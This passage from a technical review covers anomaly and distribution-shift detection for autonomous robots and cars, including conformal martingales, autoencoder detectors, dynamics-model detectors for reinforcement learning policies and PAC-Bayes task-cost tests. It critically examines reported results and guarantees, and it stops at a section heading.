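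The remedy is to distort normal images during training. The network learns to return the clean image and to keep its output away from the distorted one. This improved detection on standard benchmarks, but the theoretical guarantee covers only distortions like those used in training.

*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) adds a distance between latent variables to the reconstruction error, which often improved detection. However, Bouman and Heskes conclude from their own experiments that distances and densities in the latent space are not always reliable either.

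### From a score to a p-value

An anomaly score has no natural unit, and Mittag and colleagues warn against reading a reconstruction error as a probability that something is wrong. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore rank each new score among the scores of known normal images. They trained their detectors on 8,160 images and collected another 2,040 for calibration. Before the car drives, the program computes the anomaly score of every calibration image and stores the sorted list. The conformal p-value of a new image is

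p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (number of calibration scores)

Suppose there are ten calibration scores: 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. A new image that scores 7 has three calibration scores at or above it, so p = 0.3. An image that scores 11 has one, so p = 0.1. An image that scores 20 has none, so p = 0. A common variant adds one to both the number of scores at or above the new one and the total number of scores, which prevents zeros and makes the guarantee exact. The difference hardly matters with 2,040 images.

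An alarm on every p-value below 0.05 would go off on about one normal frame in 20, so Cai and Koutsoukos combine several p-values. For the VAE, they draw N reconstructions of each image, each with its own error and p-value. Deep SVDD gives only one score per image, so they use the p-values of the last N frames.

To combine them they use a martingale, which works like a gambler's total in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that p-values will be small. Each p-value multiplies the total by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how boldly the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as it should be for normal data, this factor averages exactly 1 and the gambler expects no profit. Ten p-values of 0.5 reduce the total to 0.03, while ten of 0.01 raise it to almost 10 million. To avoid having to choose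 ε, the detector averages the result over all values from 0 to 1:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ εpᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The alarm rule uses the logarithm of M because M becomes very large. The SVDD detector raises an alarm as soon as log M exceeds a threshold, while the VAE detector feeds log M into a CUSUM test.

The 2020 paper treated the VAE's N p-values as independent. In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew this assumption, because all N reconstructions start from the same image. About one normal image in 20 has a score in the top 5%. If all ten of its reconstructions have p-values of about 0.05, the martingale with ε = 0.5 is 3,125, although the image is only one piece of weak evidence. The VAE's martingale is therefore a useful score but has no guarantee, so its threshold has to be set by experiment.

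### Braking in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, brakes to stop the car 1 to 3 metres short. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, and the training images used values up to 20. Rain changed the images but not the tyres' grip, so the anomaly was only in the sensor input.

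In 108 of the 200 episodes, the rain stayed within the training range. In the other 92, it gradually rose past 20. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. Both detectors flagged all 92. For each number of p-values, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, or the faster one where two settings tied. The run times are from a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

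| Detector | p-values combined | Normal episodes with a false alarm | Average delay (frames) | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 19.84 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 18.65 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 18.46 | 75.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 20.85 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 17.78 | 2.2 ms |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 13.29 | 2.2 ms |

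At 20 frames a second, most of the delays are between 0.6 and 1 second. A car at 97 km/h covers about 24 metres in 0.9 seconds. But the delay starts when the rain level passes 20, when the images have hardly changed and the distance estimate is still good.

Deep SVDD was as accurate as the VAE and much faster. With 20 reconstructions, the VAE took longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, so it could not keep up with the camera, although the paper describes every configuration as fast enough. The VAE was also more sensitive to irrelevant detail. In one normal episode, its score rose as the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct well.

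The false-alarm figures are limited evidence of how rarely the detector raises false alarms. If every normal episode lasted about seven seconds, as the illustrated one did, the 108 episodes total less than 13 minutes of driving. A detector that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time. The threshold search also used detection delays from rainy episodes, which would not be available when tuning a detector only on normal data.

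Their other experiment tested the detectors against an attack on a network that steers directly from camera images, in which two black lines painted on the road can lead the car off course. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detectors on 506 images of normal driving and calibrated them on another 127. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes with painted lines, 69 of which ended in a crash. The lines were designed to mislead only the steering network, and the researchers left open whether an attacker could mislead the detector at the same time.

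The 2022 paper added real driving data from Ford. Cai and Koutsoukos trained on one vehicle's drive in cloudy weather, mostly on a freeway, and tested on 50 normal episodes and 50 from a sunny residential area. No setting raised a false alarm, and the worst setting missed one of the 50 residential episodes. Without further refinements, the average detection delay was 10 to 14 frames, or 1.4 to 2 seconds at the camera's seven frames a second. This was probably an easy test, because the weather and the type of road both changed completely.

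### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If they are, the probability that a normal image gets a p-value below 0.05 is at most about 5%. This holds for any score, even a random one that cannot tell abnormal images from normal ones, because the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed detections.

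The martingale has a stronger guarantee. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains it with Ville's inequality. If the game is fair, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 1,000 would therefore have at most a 0.1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs. This guarantee applies to a single game that never restarts. With a sliding window, every new frame starts another game, so the chance of a false alarm builds up over time.

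Consecutive camera frames are not exchangeable with a shuffled set of calibration images. If a car drives for an hour in rain that is heavy but still within the training range, every frame may have a p-value near 0.1. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the martingale would grow without end on such a sequence, even though each frame is normal. They use a short window instead, on the assumption that frames within it differ mainly by random noise. In 2022 they chose its length by measuring how many frames the correlation between scores takes to fade, which was about nine in the braking test. Frames inside a window of ten are still correlated, so the window makes false alarms rarer but does not restore the guarantee.

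The choice of calibration images can cause a similar problem. For the Ford data, Cai and Koutsoukos split a single drive at random, so many calibration images were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. The network probably scores these images lower than it would score images from a new drive on the same road in the same weather, which would make p-values on the new drive too small.

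One solution is to calibrate on whole episodes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) computes one score for each normal episode and sets the threshold from those scores. Correlation between frames is then not a problem, provided that new episodes are independent of the old ones and come from the same source. But a 5% false-alarm rate per episode requires at least 19 calibration episodes, however many frames each contains. *CODiT* (2022) still uses short windows but scores each one as a sequence. Its network learns how normal sequences respond to transformations in time, and a window that responds differently gets a high score. This could detect abnormal motion even when each frame is normal on its own.

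The original conformal martingale ranked each new score among all earlier ones, including those from operation. As *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains, scores from after a change then enter the comparison and make later ones look ordinary. A fixed calibration set avoids this, but recent work has found a flaw in it too, because all p-values then depend on the same sample. If that sample's scores happen to be low, every later p-value will tend to be too small, and the total can keep growing even though nothing has changed.

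*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) shows how to calculate this dependence exactly, so that the gambler can be paid at corrected odds that make the game fair again. With nine calibration scores, the first new score has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the chance that the second also exceeds all nine is 2 in 11, because the first result suggests that the calibration scores were low.

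This repair still assumes exchangeable data, and the guarantees available for dependent data are weaker. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reports proofs that conformal thresholds remain valid for many dependent processes if one accepts a somewhat higher false-alarm rate. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives earlier scores different weights when setting the threshold, so the threshold can follow a changing signal.

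### Which feature changed

An alarm is more useful if it indicates a cause. If rain obscures the camera's view, for example, a car might switch to radar. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues looked for the cause in the latent variables. In an ordinary VAE, each latent variable responds to a mixture of features, such as rain, brightness and road layout. A β-VAE multiplies the penalty on the latent distributions by a number β. When β is slightly above 1, the few variables that carry most of the information separate from the rest, and some respond mainly to one feature. None of the variables carries much information if β is too high.

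They searched for the best combination of β and number of latent variables, and chose β = 1.4 with 30 variables. To find out which variables respond to rain, they measured how much each one changed from image to image in scenes that differed mainly in rain. They did the same for brightness. They then used five variables together as the detector, variable 2 as the indicator for rain, and variable 25 as the indicator for brightness. The separation was far from complete. The chosen network scored 0.0018 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation, and variable 25 also had the second-strongest response to rain.

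The score of a latent variable is its divergence from a standard normal distribution, ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder outputs. The score is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1. The detector averages the scores of the five variables, then computes p-values, a martingale over 20 frames and a CUSUM total. Each indicator computes the same quantities from the score of its single variable.

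The test was again in CARLA, at 0.5 metres a second. The training data covered rain and brightness levels up to 50%. When the rain rose from 40% to 60%, the detector and the rain indicator raised alarms, but the brightness indicator did not. Raising the brightness instead triggered the detector and the brightness indicator but not the rain indicator, and raising both triggered both indicators. On an unfamiliar road with ordinary weather, only the detector raised an alarm, which correctly suggested a cause other than rain or brightness. After an alarm, the simulator's autopilot took over the steering. A real car has no such fallback, because the autopilot relied on exact information from the simulator.

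The detector's F1 score was 96.98%. Using five variables instead of all 30 cut the run time from about 400 milliseconds to 74, just under the 77 milliseconds between frames. The average delay was 12.6 frames, or about one second. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of only 46% on the unfamiliar road, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 score of almost 97% that partly comes from the same scene. Their formulas for precision and recall are also swapped, though this leaves F1 unchanged.

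Real photographs were more difficult. The method needs scenes in which one feature varies while the others stay roughly constant, and the researchers had trouble finding any. In a preliminary test on nuImages, a collection of street scenes, the detector flagged 65 of 70 images in which traffic or pedestrians were missing. It missed the first five because the window had not yet filled with unusual frames. An indicator can identify only features chosen in advance.

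In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) made the latent variables depend on the monitored network's output. For a classifier, the score can then be the distance from an image to the centre of its predicted class, so an image that would be normal for one class can count as unusual for another.

### A robot with a slow computer

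In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) put a β-VAE detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. The robot ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer. Images of an empty lane counted as normal, and images with an obstacle in the lane counted as out-of-distribution. The robot drove towards an obstacle 70 cm away and was supposed to stop as soon as a score exceeded the threshold.

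The vehicle stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs (87.5%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. Before each of the five collisions, the camera captured an image that scored above the threshold, but the detector finished scoring it too late for the vehicle to stop. The camera delivered 30 images a second, while the detector typically took about half a second to score one and skipped those that arrived in the meantime. Before the collisions, it took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds. The operating system did not guarantee when a program would finish, and Yuhas and colleagues recommend using one that does. They also suggest driving more slowly or lowering the threshold.

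The threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of the normal scores, so one normal image in five would exceed it. The detector processed about seven images per run. If these were independent, the robot would have a 79% chance of stopping within seven images on an empty track. Correlation between images would lower that figure, but the experiment included no runs without an obstacle, so the real rate of needless stops is unknown.

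Later work with the same kind of robot also addressed the shortage of computing power. *Demo Abstract* (2022) describes a Duckiebot whose detector shares a computer with lane following and object detection, and sends an emergency stop if an image is unfamiliar. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) shrinks the β-VAE for a robot with 2 GB of memory. It discards the decoder after training, because a score based on latent variables needs only the encoder.

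### Alarms about harmless changes

The main objection to all these detectors is that they also raise alarms about harmless changes. In 36 of the 105 episodes with painted lines, the alarm sounded but the car did not crash. Cai and Koutsoukos call it an open question how to distinguish harmful from harmless attacks using only the images.

In 2022, Cai and Koutsoukos weighted each pixel's reconstruction error using a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel influences the monitored network's output. A poorly reconstructed road sign therefore adds little to the score if the braking network does not use it. With ten reconstructions and the same thresholds, the weighting increased the average detection delay from 18.65 to 23.36 frames, with no false alarms before or after the change. They regard the later alarm as more appropriate because light rain above the limit barely affects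 the distance estimate. But the map comes from the same network whose reliability is in doubt, and it may highlight the wrong pixels on an unfamiliar image.

*WATCH* (2025) changes the martingale instead of the score, weighting it to adjust for changes in the inputs. In a test on medical spending data, the population changed, but the change was harmless because the true values still fell within the model's predicted ranges at least 90% of the time, which was the target. A standard conformal martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted version did not. However, a monitor needs the true values to check predictions in this way, and they may not be available in time to prevent an accident, such as when a car misjudges its distance to an obstacle.

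## Checking state transitions against a learned dynamics model

A motor can fail without changing anything a camera detector would notice. Suppose a small robot is moving at 1 metre a second when its controller commands it to brake. In training, the next speed reading after this command was always about 0.8. Now the drive is stuck, and the next reading is 1 again. Readings of 1 were common in training, so a detector that scores each state separately has no basis for flagging either reading. But the transition from 1 to 1 after a brake command never occurred in training.

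A detector can find such faults with a dynamics model, which learns from normal runs to predict the next state. As with the water tank, the residual is the anomaly score. The robot's log usually contains only the command, not what the motor did with it. The command is enough to detect a fault, because the detector looks for a mismatch between the command and the result. Most research on this approach uses policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulators.

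### Uncertainty inside the policy

The earliest detectors for reinforcement learning looked for signs of uncertainty in the trained networks and used no dynamics model. A policy that chooses among four actions gives each a probability p, and the entropy −Σ p ln p measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities give 1.39, the maximum. High entropy may mean that the state is unfamiliar, but it may also mean that several actions are equally good.

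Other detectors use the value network, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) obtained several estimates for each state and used their spread to measure how unfamiliar the state was. They produced the estimates with either the bootstrap, which trains several estimators on different random resamples of the data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each pass. Bootstrap estimators tend to agree where data are plentiful, and they tended to be more reliable than dropout throughout training. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, did best.

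These methods miss the stuck drive because a speed of 1 is familiar, so the estimates agree and the policy's confidence is high. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A value-uncertainty detector based on dropout had an AUROC of 0.877 for states the robot had rarely visited in training. When the researchers changed the motors' torque, the detector's AUROC was 0.376, worse than chance.

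### Predicting the next readings

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used prediction errors instead. Their recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) predicts a distribution for a sensor's next reading from the history of readings. The network takes an extra input between 0 and 1. Given 0.9, for example, it should return the value that the next reading will fall below 90% of the time. Random values of this input therefore produce random samples of possible next readings.

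The detector has five such models for each sensor and draws eight samples from each, which gives 40 predictions of the next observation. The anomaly score is their average distance from what the sensors actually measure:

A(t) = (1/40) Σᵢ ‖o(t) − ôᵢ(t)‖₁

Here o(t) is the observation, ôᵢ(t) is the i-th prediction, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all sensors. A CUSUM test then turns the scores into alarms. RIQN doesn't receive the action, so it learns how readings usually follow one another under the trained policy.

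Danesh and Fern tested it in seven simulated environments, using 10,000 normal episodes from each for training. They chose anomalies that didn't make the policy fail at once, because a robot that has already fallen over is trivial to detect. Memory and the ensemble both improved detection. Replacing the recurrent part with a fixed window of readings lowered the AUROC on Ant from 0.865 to 0.798. Using one model instead of five lowered the AUROC on a simulated two-legged walker from 0.851 to 0.781.

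Feeding the predictions back into the network to look 10 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slow sensor drift, which barely shows in one step. It made detection worse when a sensor suddenly read zero.

In six of the seven environments, RIQN's AUROC was at least 0.979 for sensor anomalies but only 0.783 to 0.839 for dynamics anomalies, such as wind, altered gravity or weaker engines. In the seventh, the walker, it was 0.740 for sensor anomalies and 0.867 for dynamics anomalies. The dynamics anomalies, which RIQN usually detected less well, generally reduced the reward more. In LunarLander, where the policy lands a spacecraft, the average reward fell from 213.5 to between 124 and 186 with sensor anomalies, and to between 81 and 118 with dynamics anomalies.

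False alarms were a bigger obstacle. RIQN raised them on 7% to 17% of normal time steps, and Danesh and Fern wrote that practical use would require a rate orders of magnitude lower.

### The closest of many guesses

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced, does take the action into account. Each network in the ensemble learns from a different resample of normal transitions. Given a state and an action, it outputs a distribution over the next state, and the detector draws samples from it. The score is the error of the best sample:

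score(t) = minᵢ ‖s(t+1) − ŝᵢ(t+1)‖

The minimum distance to the predictions matters when an action can have several normal outcomes. Suppose a wheel either grips or slips, so the next speed is 3 or 1 with equal probability, and half of the predictions are near each value. If the measured speed is 3, its average distance to the predictions is about 1. The average is also about 1 if the measured speed is 2, which never happens in normal operation. An average like RIQN's is therefore the same for both speeds, but the minimum is about 0 for a speed of 3 and about 1 for a speed of 2.

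Using the minimum can make the score misleadingly low in states with little training data. The networks' predictions differ there and their samples scatter widely, so one sample may land near the measured state by chance.

PEDM is good at catching abrupt, strong changes. Nasvytis and colleagues tested it on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. PEDM with a CUSUM test raised the alarm after an average of 1.1 steps when a strong constant force began pushing the cart, and after 127 steps when the force was weak.

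### Noise that lasts longer than one step

Nasvytis and colleagues found a type of disturbance that PEDM hardly notices at all. Their simplest test has a constant state, so the sensor readings consist only of noise. At first, the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it. Then it becomes correlated:

Y(t) = φ Y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here Y is the noise, ε is a new random value at each step, and φ (0.95 in their illustrations) sets how much of the previous noise carries over. High readings now tend to follow high ones, as they might with dirt on a lens, but the overall size of the noise stays the same. A model trained before the change predicts the average reading, which is the best prediction when the noise is independent. It still predicts the average after the change, and its errors are no larger than before. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.51.

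To detect such changes, Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER, which analyzes the last ten readings of each sensor as a single window. It computes several hundred features of this window, such as the number of peaks, the dominant frequencies and the correlation between successive readings. For each sensor, an isolation forest scores these features by repeatedly splitting the data at random and giving high scores to points that need few splits to separate from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all sensors to get the anomaly score.

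DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 on the pure-noise test and 0.83 on a second version in which the noise depends on its value two steps earlier. With correlated noise on the sensors of three simulated robots and mechanisms, DEXTER outperformed PEDM and two statistical change detectors in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was light noise on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. PEDM did well on Reacher whenever the noise carried over from one step to the next, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87.

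Looking at a window can delay detection. DEXTER with a CUSUM test raised no alarm before the 200-step episodes ended when the cart was pushed strongly, although PEDM caught that push almost immediately. With the weak push, DEXTER needed 48 steps, far fewer than PEDM. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

DEXTER is also slow, because it computes so many features. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the windows and the isolation forests but replaced the 794 features with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

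k = c · exp(−d / σ²), with d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

where c and σ are constants that the engineer has to set. If all ten readings are equal, d is 0 and k takes its highest value, c. The more the readings jump around, the closer k gets to 0.

Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why these features detect correlated noise, although neither measures correlation directly. A short calculation suggests a reason. If noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent from step to step, d averages 18 over a window of ten, and the window's average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If successive values instead have a correlation of 0.95, d averages only about 4, because neighbouring readings stay close together. The standard deviation of the window's average rises to 0.92, because deviations cancel out much less. Both features therefore change considerably even though the noise in a single reading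 stays the same size.

DEEDEE trained in 2.17 seconds on 45 episodes, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The researchers report a roughly 600-fold reduction relative to DEXTER. DEEDEE was also slightly more accurate than DEXTER on correlated noise, doing better in 16 of 24 settings and tying in one. It did less well against strong, constant disturbances. For four of the five severe disturbances on Reacher, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72, while PEDM's was between 0.95 and 0.99.

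Neither feature was enough alone. The similarity measure scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to chance, on the Reacher arm with constant disturbances, but with correlated sensor noise on the same arm, it matched or nearly matched the full detector in most settings.

DEXTER and DEEDEE use neither the actions nor the relationships between sensors, so they are not strictly transition models. They could miss the stuck drive if a steady speed of 1 was common in training, because the window would not show that the controller had ordered the robot to brake.

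### A definition and a guarantee

Prashant and colleagues formally define a transition as out-of-distribution if its probability in operation differs from its probability in training. They distinguish two situations. In the first, the robot is in a state that it rarely visited in training, or whose outcome is highly random whatever the robot does. In the second, the environment now follows different rules.

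A single transition cannot reveal every change that this definition covers. If a robot's wheels slipped half the time in training and now slip 60% of the time, each slip or grip is still an ordinary event, and only a count over many steps would show the difference. In practice, Prashant and colleagues' detector flags transitions that were unlikely in training.

The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one reconstructs the new state, with the previous state as additional input. The action isn't an input because the policy determines it from the previous state. Transitions that were common in training should have low reconstruction errors. The threshold is the δ-quantile of the reconstruction errors on normal transitions, and the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors are at or above it.

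According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ. The guarantee requires assuming that abnormal transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, because normal data contain no information about how large the errors on abnormal transitions will be. This assumption can be false if an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar states well.

Even if the assumption holds, guaranteeing a high detection rate causes many false alarms. For a detection rate of 95%, δ is 0.05, so 95% of normal errors are also above the threshold, and a detector with a single autoencoder would raise a false alarm on 95% of normal transitions. If the five errors are independent, requiring all of them to be high reduces both the false alarm rate and the guaranteed detection rate to 77% (0.95⁵). Prashant and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work. The usual conformal threshold,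 near the top of the sorted list, limits false alarms instead of guaranteeing detection.

The detector's scores are more useful than its guarantee. When Prashant and colleagues altered the physics or disturbed the actions in four simulated environments, their detector's AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.814. PEDM and DEXTER scored lower in every environment, from 0.648 to 0.799, though DEXTER was better at detecting random action disturbances in three of the four. For unfamiliar states in an unchanged environment, their detector scored between 0.771 and 0.936. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so these results aren't evidence for the guarantee.

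### Running the step backwards

A large prediction error may mean that something is wrong, or only that the step was hard to predict. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tried to distinguish these cases by adding a second model that predicts backwards. They reasoned that if a normal step is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out when the detector compares the two. The idea for their detector, ACTI, came from statistical physics, where the probabilities of a process and its time reversal are related, but they do not claim that ACTI measures a physical quantity.

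The forward model predicts the change from state s(t) to s(t+1), given s(t) and the action a(t). The backward model predicts the change from s(t+1) back to s(t), given s(t+1) and the same action. Mittag and colleagues treat the errors of both models on normal data as Gaussian, so each error corresponds to a probability density, q_f for the forward model and q_r for the backward one. The contrast between them is

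i(t) = log q_f(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) − log q_r(s(t) | s(t+1), a(t))

An anomaly can push this contrast either up or down, so the detector measures how far it is from its usual value at the same step of an episode:

z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / max(σ(t), 10⁻⁶)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the contrast at step t across normal episodes. If the contrast at step 300 is normally 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then measured values of 3.5 and 0.5 both give z = 3. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z:

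S(t) = (1/20) Σⱼ z(t−j), for j = 0 to 19

At the start of an episode, the average covers the steps so far. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, ACTI detected moderate anomalies well only when both high and low contrasts counted as abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.922 with both, 0.491 with only high contrasts and 0.548 with only low ones.

Mittag and colleagues then tested which parts of the design mattered. They trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments and used four anomalies: random sensor noise, sensors that intermittently read zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator. They compared each score recorded under an anomaly with the score at the same step of an undisturbed twin episode. The table shows the average effect of each part. The figures for smoothing and step-by-step comparison come from medium-strength anomalies, and the others from all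 strengths.

| Part of the design | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the models the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Comparing with normal values at the same step, not over all steps | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
| Adding the backward model to the forward one | −0.002 (not statistically significant) | 2.2 steps longer |

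The backward model, the original idea behind the detector, brought no demonstrable benefit. Without it, the detector was faster and its average precision was slightly but significantly better, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. They suggest two reasons. Comparing each value with normal values at the same step may already remove most of the shared difficulty. The two models also learn from the same transitions with the same action labels, so their errors may be too similar for comparing them to help much.

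The small gain from including the action is surprising after the example of the stuck drive. One explanation is that the policies were nearly deterministic, so a model could mostly infer the action from the state. In the environments with a few discrete actions, the policies took a random action on only 5% of steps. In the others, a little noise was added to their commands. Three of the four anomalies also changed only the recorded sensor readings, and a model without actions can often detect such changes.

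Including the action can matter much more for some faults. In another test, the observations in LunarLander arrived several steps late. Delayed readings still follow each other normally, but they no longer match the commands. The version without actions had an AUROC of 0.517, little better than chance, while ACTI had about 0.68.

ACTI ranked first among the 15 detectors in the study, with an average AUROC 0.041 higher than PEDM's. Smoothing alone raised ACTI's AUROC by almost as much, and Mittag and colleagues describe no smoothing for PEDM. ACTI's lead may therefore come largely from averaging over 20 steps rather than from a better dynamics model. The lead was largest for the weakest anomalies (0.923 for ACTI and 0.827 for PEDM), where averaging should help most. Comparing ACTI with a smoothed version of PEDM would settle the question.

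The difference in speed is clearer. Across the environments, ACTI took a median of 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, PEDM took 222, and DEXTER took about 18,000. PEDM is slower than ACTI because it has to sample from an ensemble with nearly nine times as many parameters. The researchers timed whole recordings and divided by the number of transitions, so a detector that receives one transition at a time would probably be slower. A robot that acts 100 times a second has 10,000 microseconds per step, so PEDM is fast enough for it and DEXTER usually is not. ACTI's speed advantage would matter more on a small onboard computer that also runs other software.

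Comparing values at the same step also assumes that episodes unfold on a similar schedule. This is reasonable for a simulated task that always starts in much the same way. A delivery robot that works all day has no meaningful "step 300", so its engineers would have to compare values at the same stage of a delivery, for example, or compare with normal values over all steps. In the tests, using all steps reduced accuracy only slightly but delayed detection by 16 steps.

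### What a prediction error mixes together

The size of a prediction error is not enough to identify its cause. Suppose a legged robot's foot lands three centimetres from where the model predicted. A motor may be failing, which is the novelty the detector is supposed to find. The ground may be loose gravel that has always shifted underfoot, in which case the error is ordinary noise. Or the model may be too small, or trained on too little data, to predict what happens when a foot touches the ground.

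The methods in this section handle noise by learning how much the outcome normally varies. If errors of three centimetres are usual on gravel, a model that predicts a distribution will include them in its normal range. Errors caused by a weak model are harder to correct for because they differ between situations. Mittag and colleagues observed that errors in normal episodes typically grow towards the end and around moments of contact, so they compare the error at each step with the normal error for that step.

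Disagreement within an ensemble indicates where the model lacks data, but it cannot replace prediction error. The detector can calculate this disagreement before the robot moves, so the result contains no information about what happens next. With the stuck drive, all the networks would agree that the speed should fall to 0.8, so their disagreement would be low despite the fault.

A small prediction error doesn't prove that the situation is familiar, either. A robot carried into an unknown building may roll across the floor exactly as predicted, even though its policy has never learned what to do there. Mittag and colleagues tried to cover such cases by adding a score for how unusual each combination of state and action is. It didn't improve the AUROC, and it delayed detection by 4.7 steps. But all four anomalies in their main test also disturbed the transitions between states, so the extra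 score had little chance to help.

Researchers also disagree about whether noise should count as an anomaly. Prashant and colleagues treat states with highly random outcomes as anomalies, even if the environment has not changed. If a robot raised an alarm on gravel it regularly crosses, a maintenance engineer looking for broken motors would consider it a false alarm. An operator deciding whether to let the policy continue could still find the alarm useful, since the robot's actions have little influence over what happens on gravel.

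None of these scores measures harm. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) found in experiments that it is difficult to separate harmless unknown events from potentially dangerous ones. A dynamics model can help detect that a robot's brakes respond 10% less strongly than before, but whether that is dangerous depends on how close the robot is to a wall.

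## Using task performance and safety predictions as the signal

A robot can measure harm directly by recording how well it does its task. If an arm that used to lift nine mugs out of ten now drops most of them, something is wrong, whatever its camera images look like. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test with guaranteed error rates. The test reacts only to shifts that worsen the robot's performance, and only after performance has dropped. Other methods try to predict the harm.

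### A limit on the normal cost

Farid and colleagues use "environment" for everything outside the robot that varies between episodes, such as the mug on the table or the obstacles and wind in a room. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1. For the arm, a successful grasp costs 0 and a failed one costs 1. Let D be the distribution that produced the training environments and D′ the one the robot now faces. The new environments count as out-of-distribution if the policy π has a higher average cost there:

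C_D′(π) > C_D(π)

Otherwise they count as within distribution, even if they look completely different.

The robot knows neither average exactly. Its average cost on the training environments is usually too optimistic, because training adapted the policy to them. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for this. Training starts from a probability distribution over policies, P₀, which the engineers choose before they look at the training environments. Training changes it into another distribution, P, and the engineers draw one policy from P for the robot to use. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average cost of this policy is no higher than C̄:

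C_D(π) ≤ C̄ = C_S(π) + √R

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

Here C_S(π) is the policy's average cost on the m training environments, and D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution P from P₀. The true cost is at most the training cost plus a penalty that grows with D₂ and shrinks as m increases. Training minimises this sum, so it can result in a slightly higher training cost if keeping P closer to P₀ reduces the penalty by more. Subtracting the penalty instead gives a lower bound, C̲.

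For an arm trained on 500 mugs, Farid and colleagues report C̄ = 0.1 with δ = 0.01, which would mean that at most 10% of grasps fail on average. These figures are inconsistent, because with 500 mugs and δ = 0.01 the formula gives a penalty of at least 0.14, even if no training grasp failed and training left the distribution unchanged.

### Two tests and three verdicts

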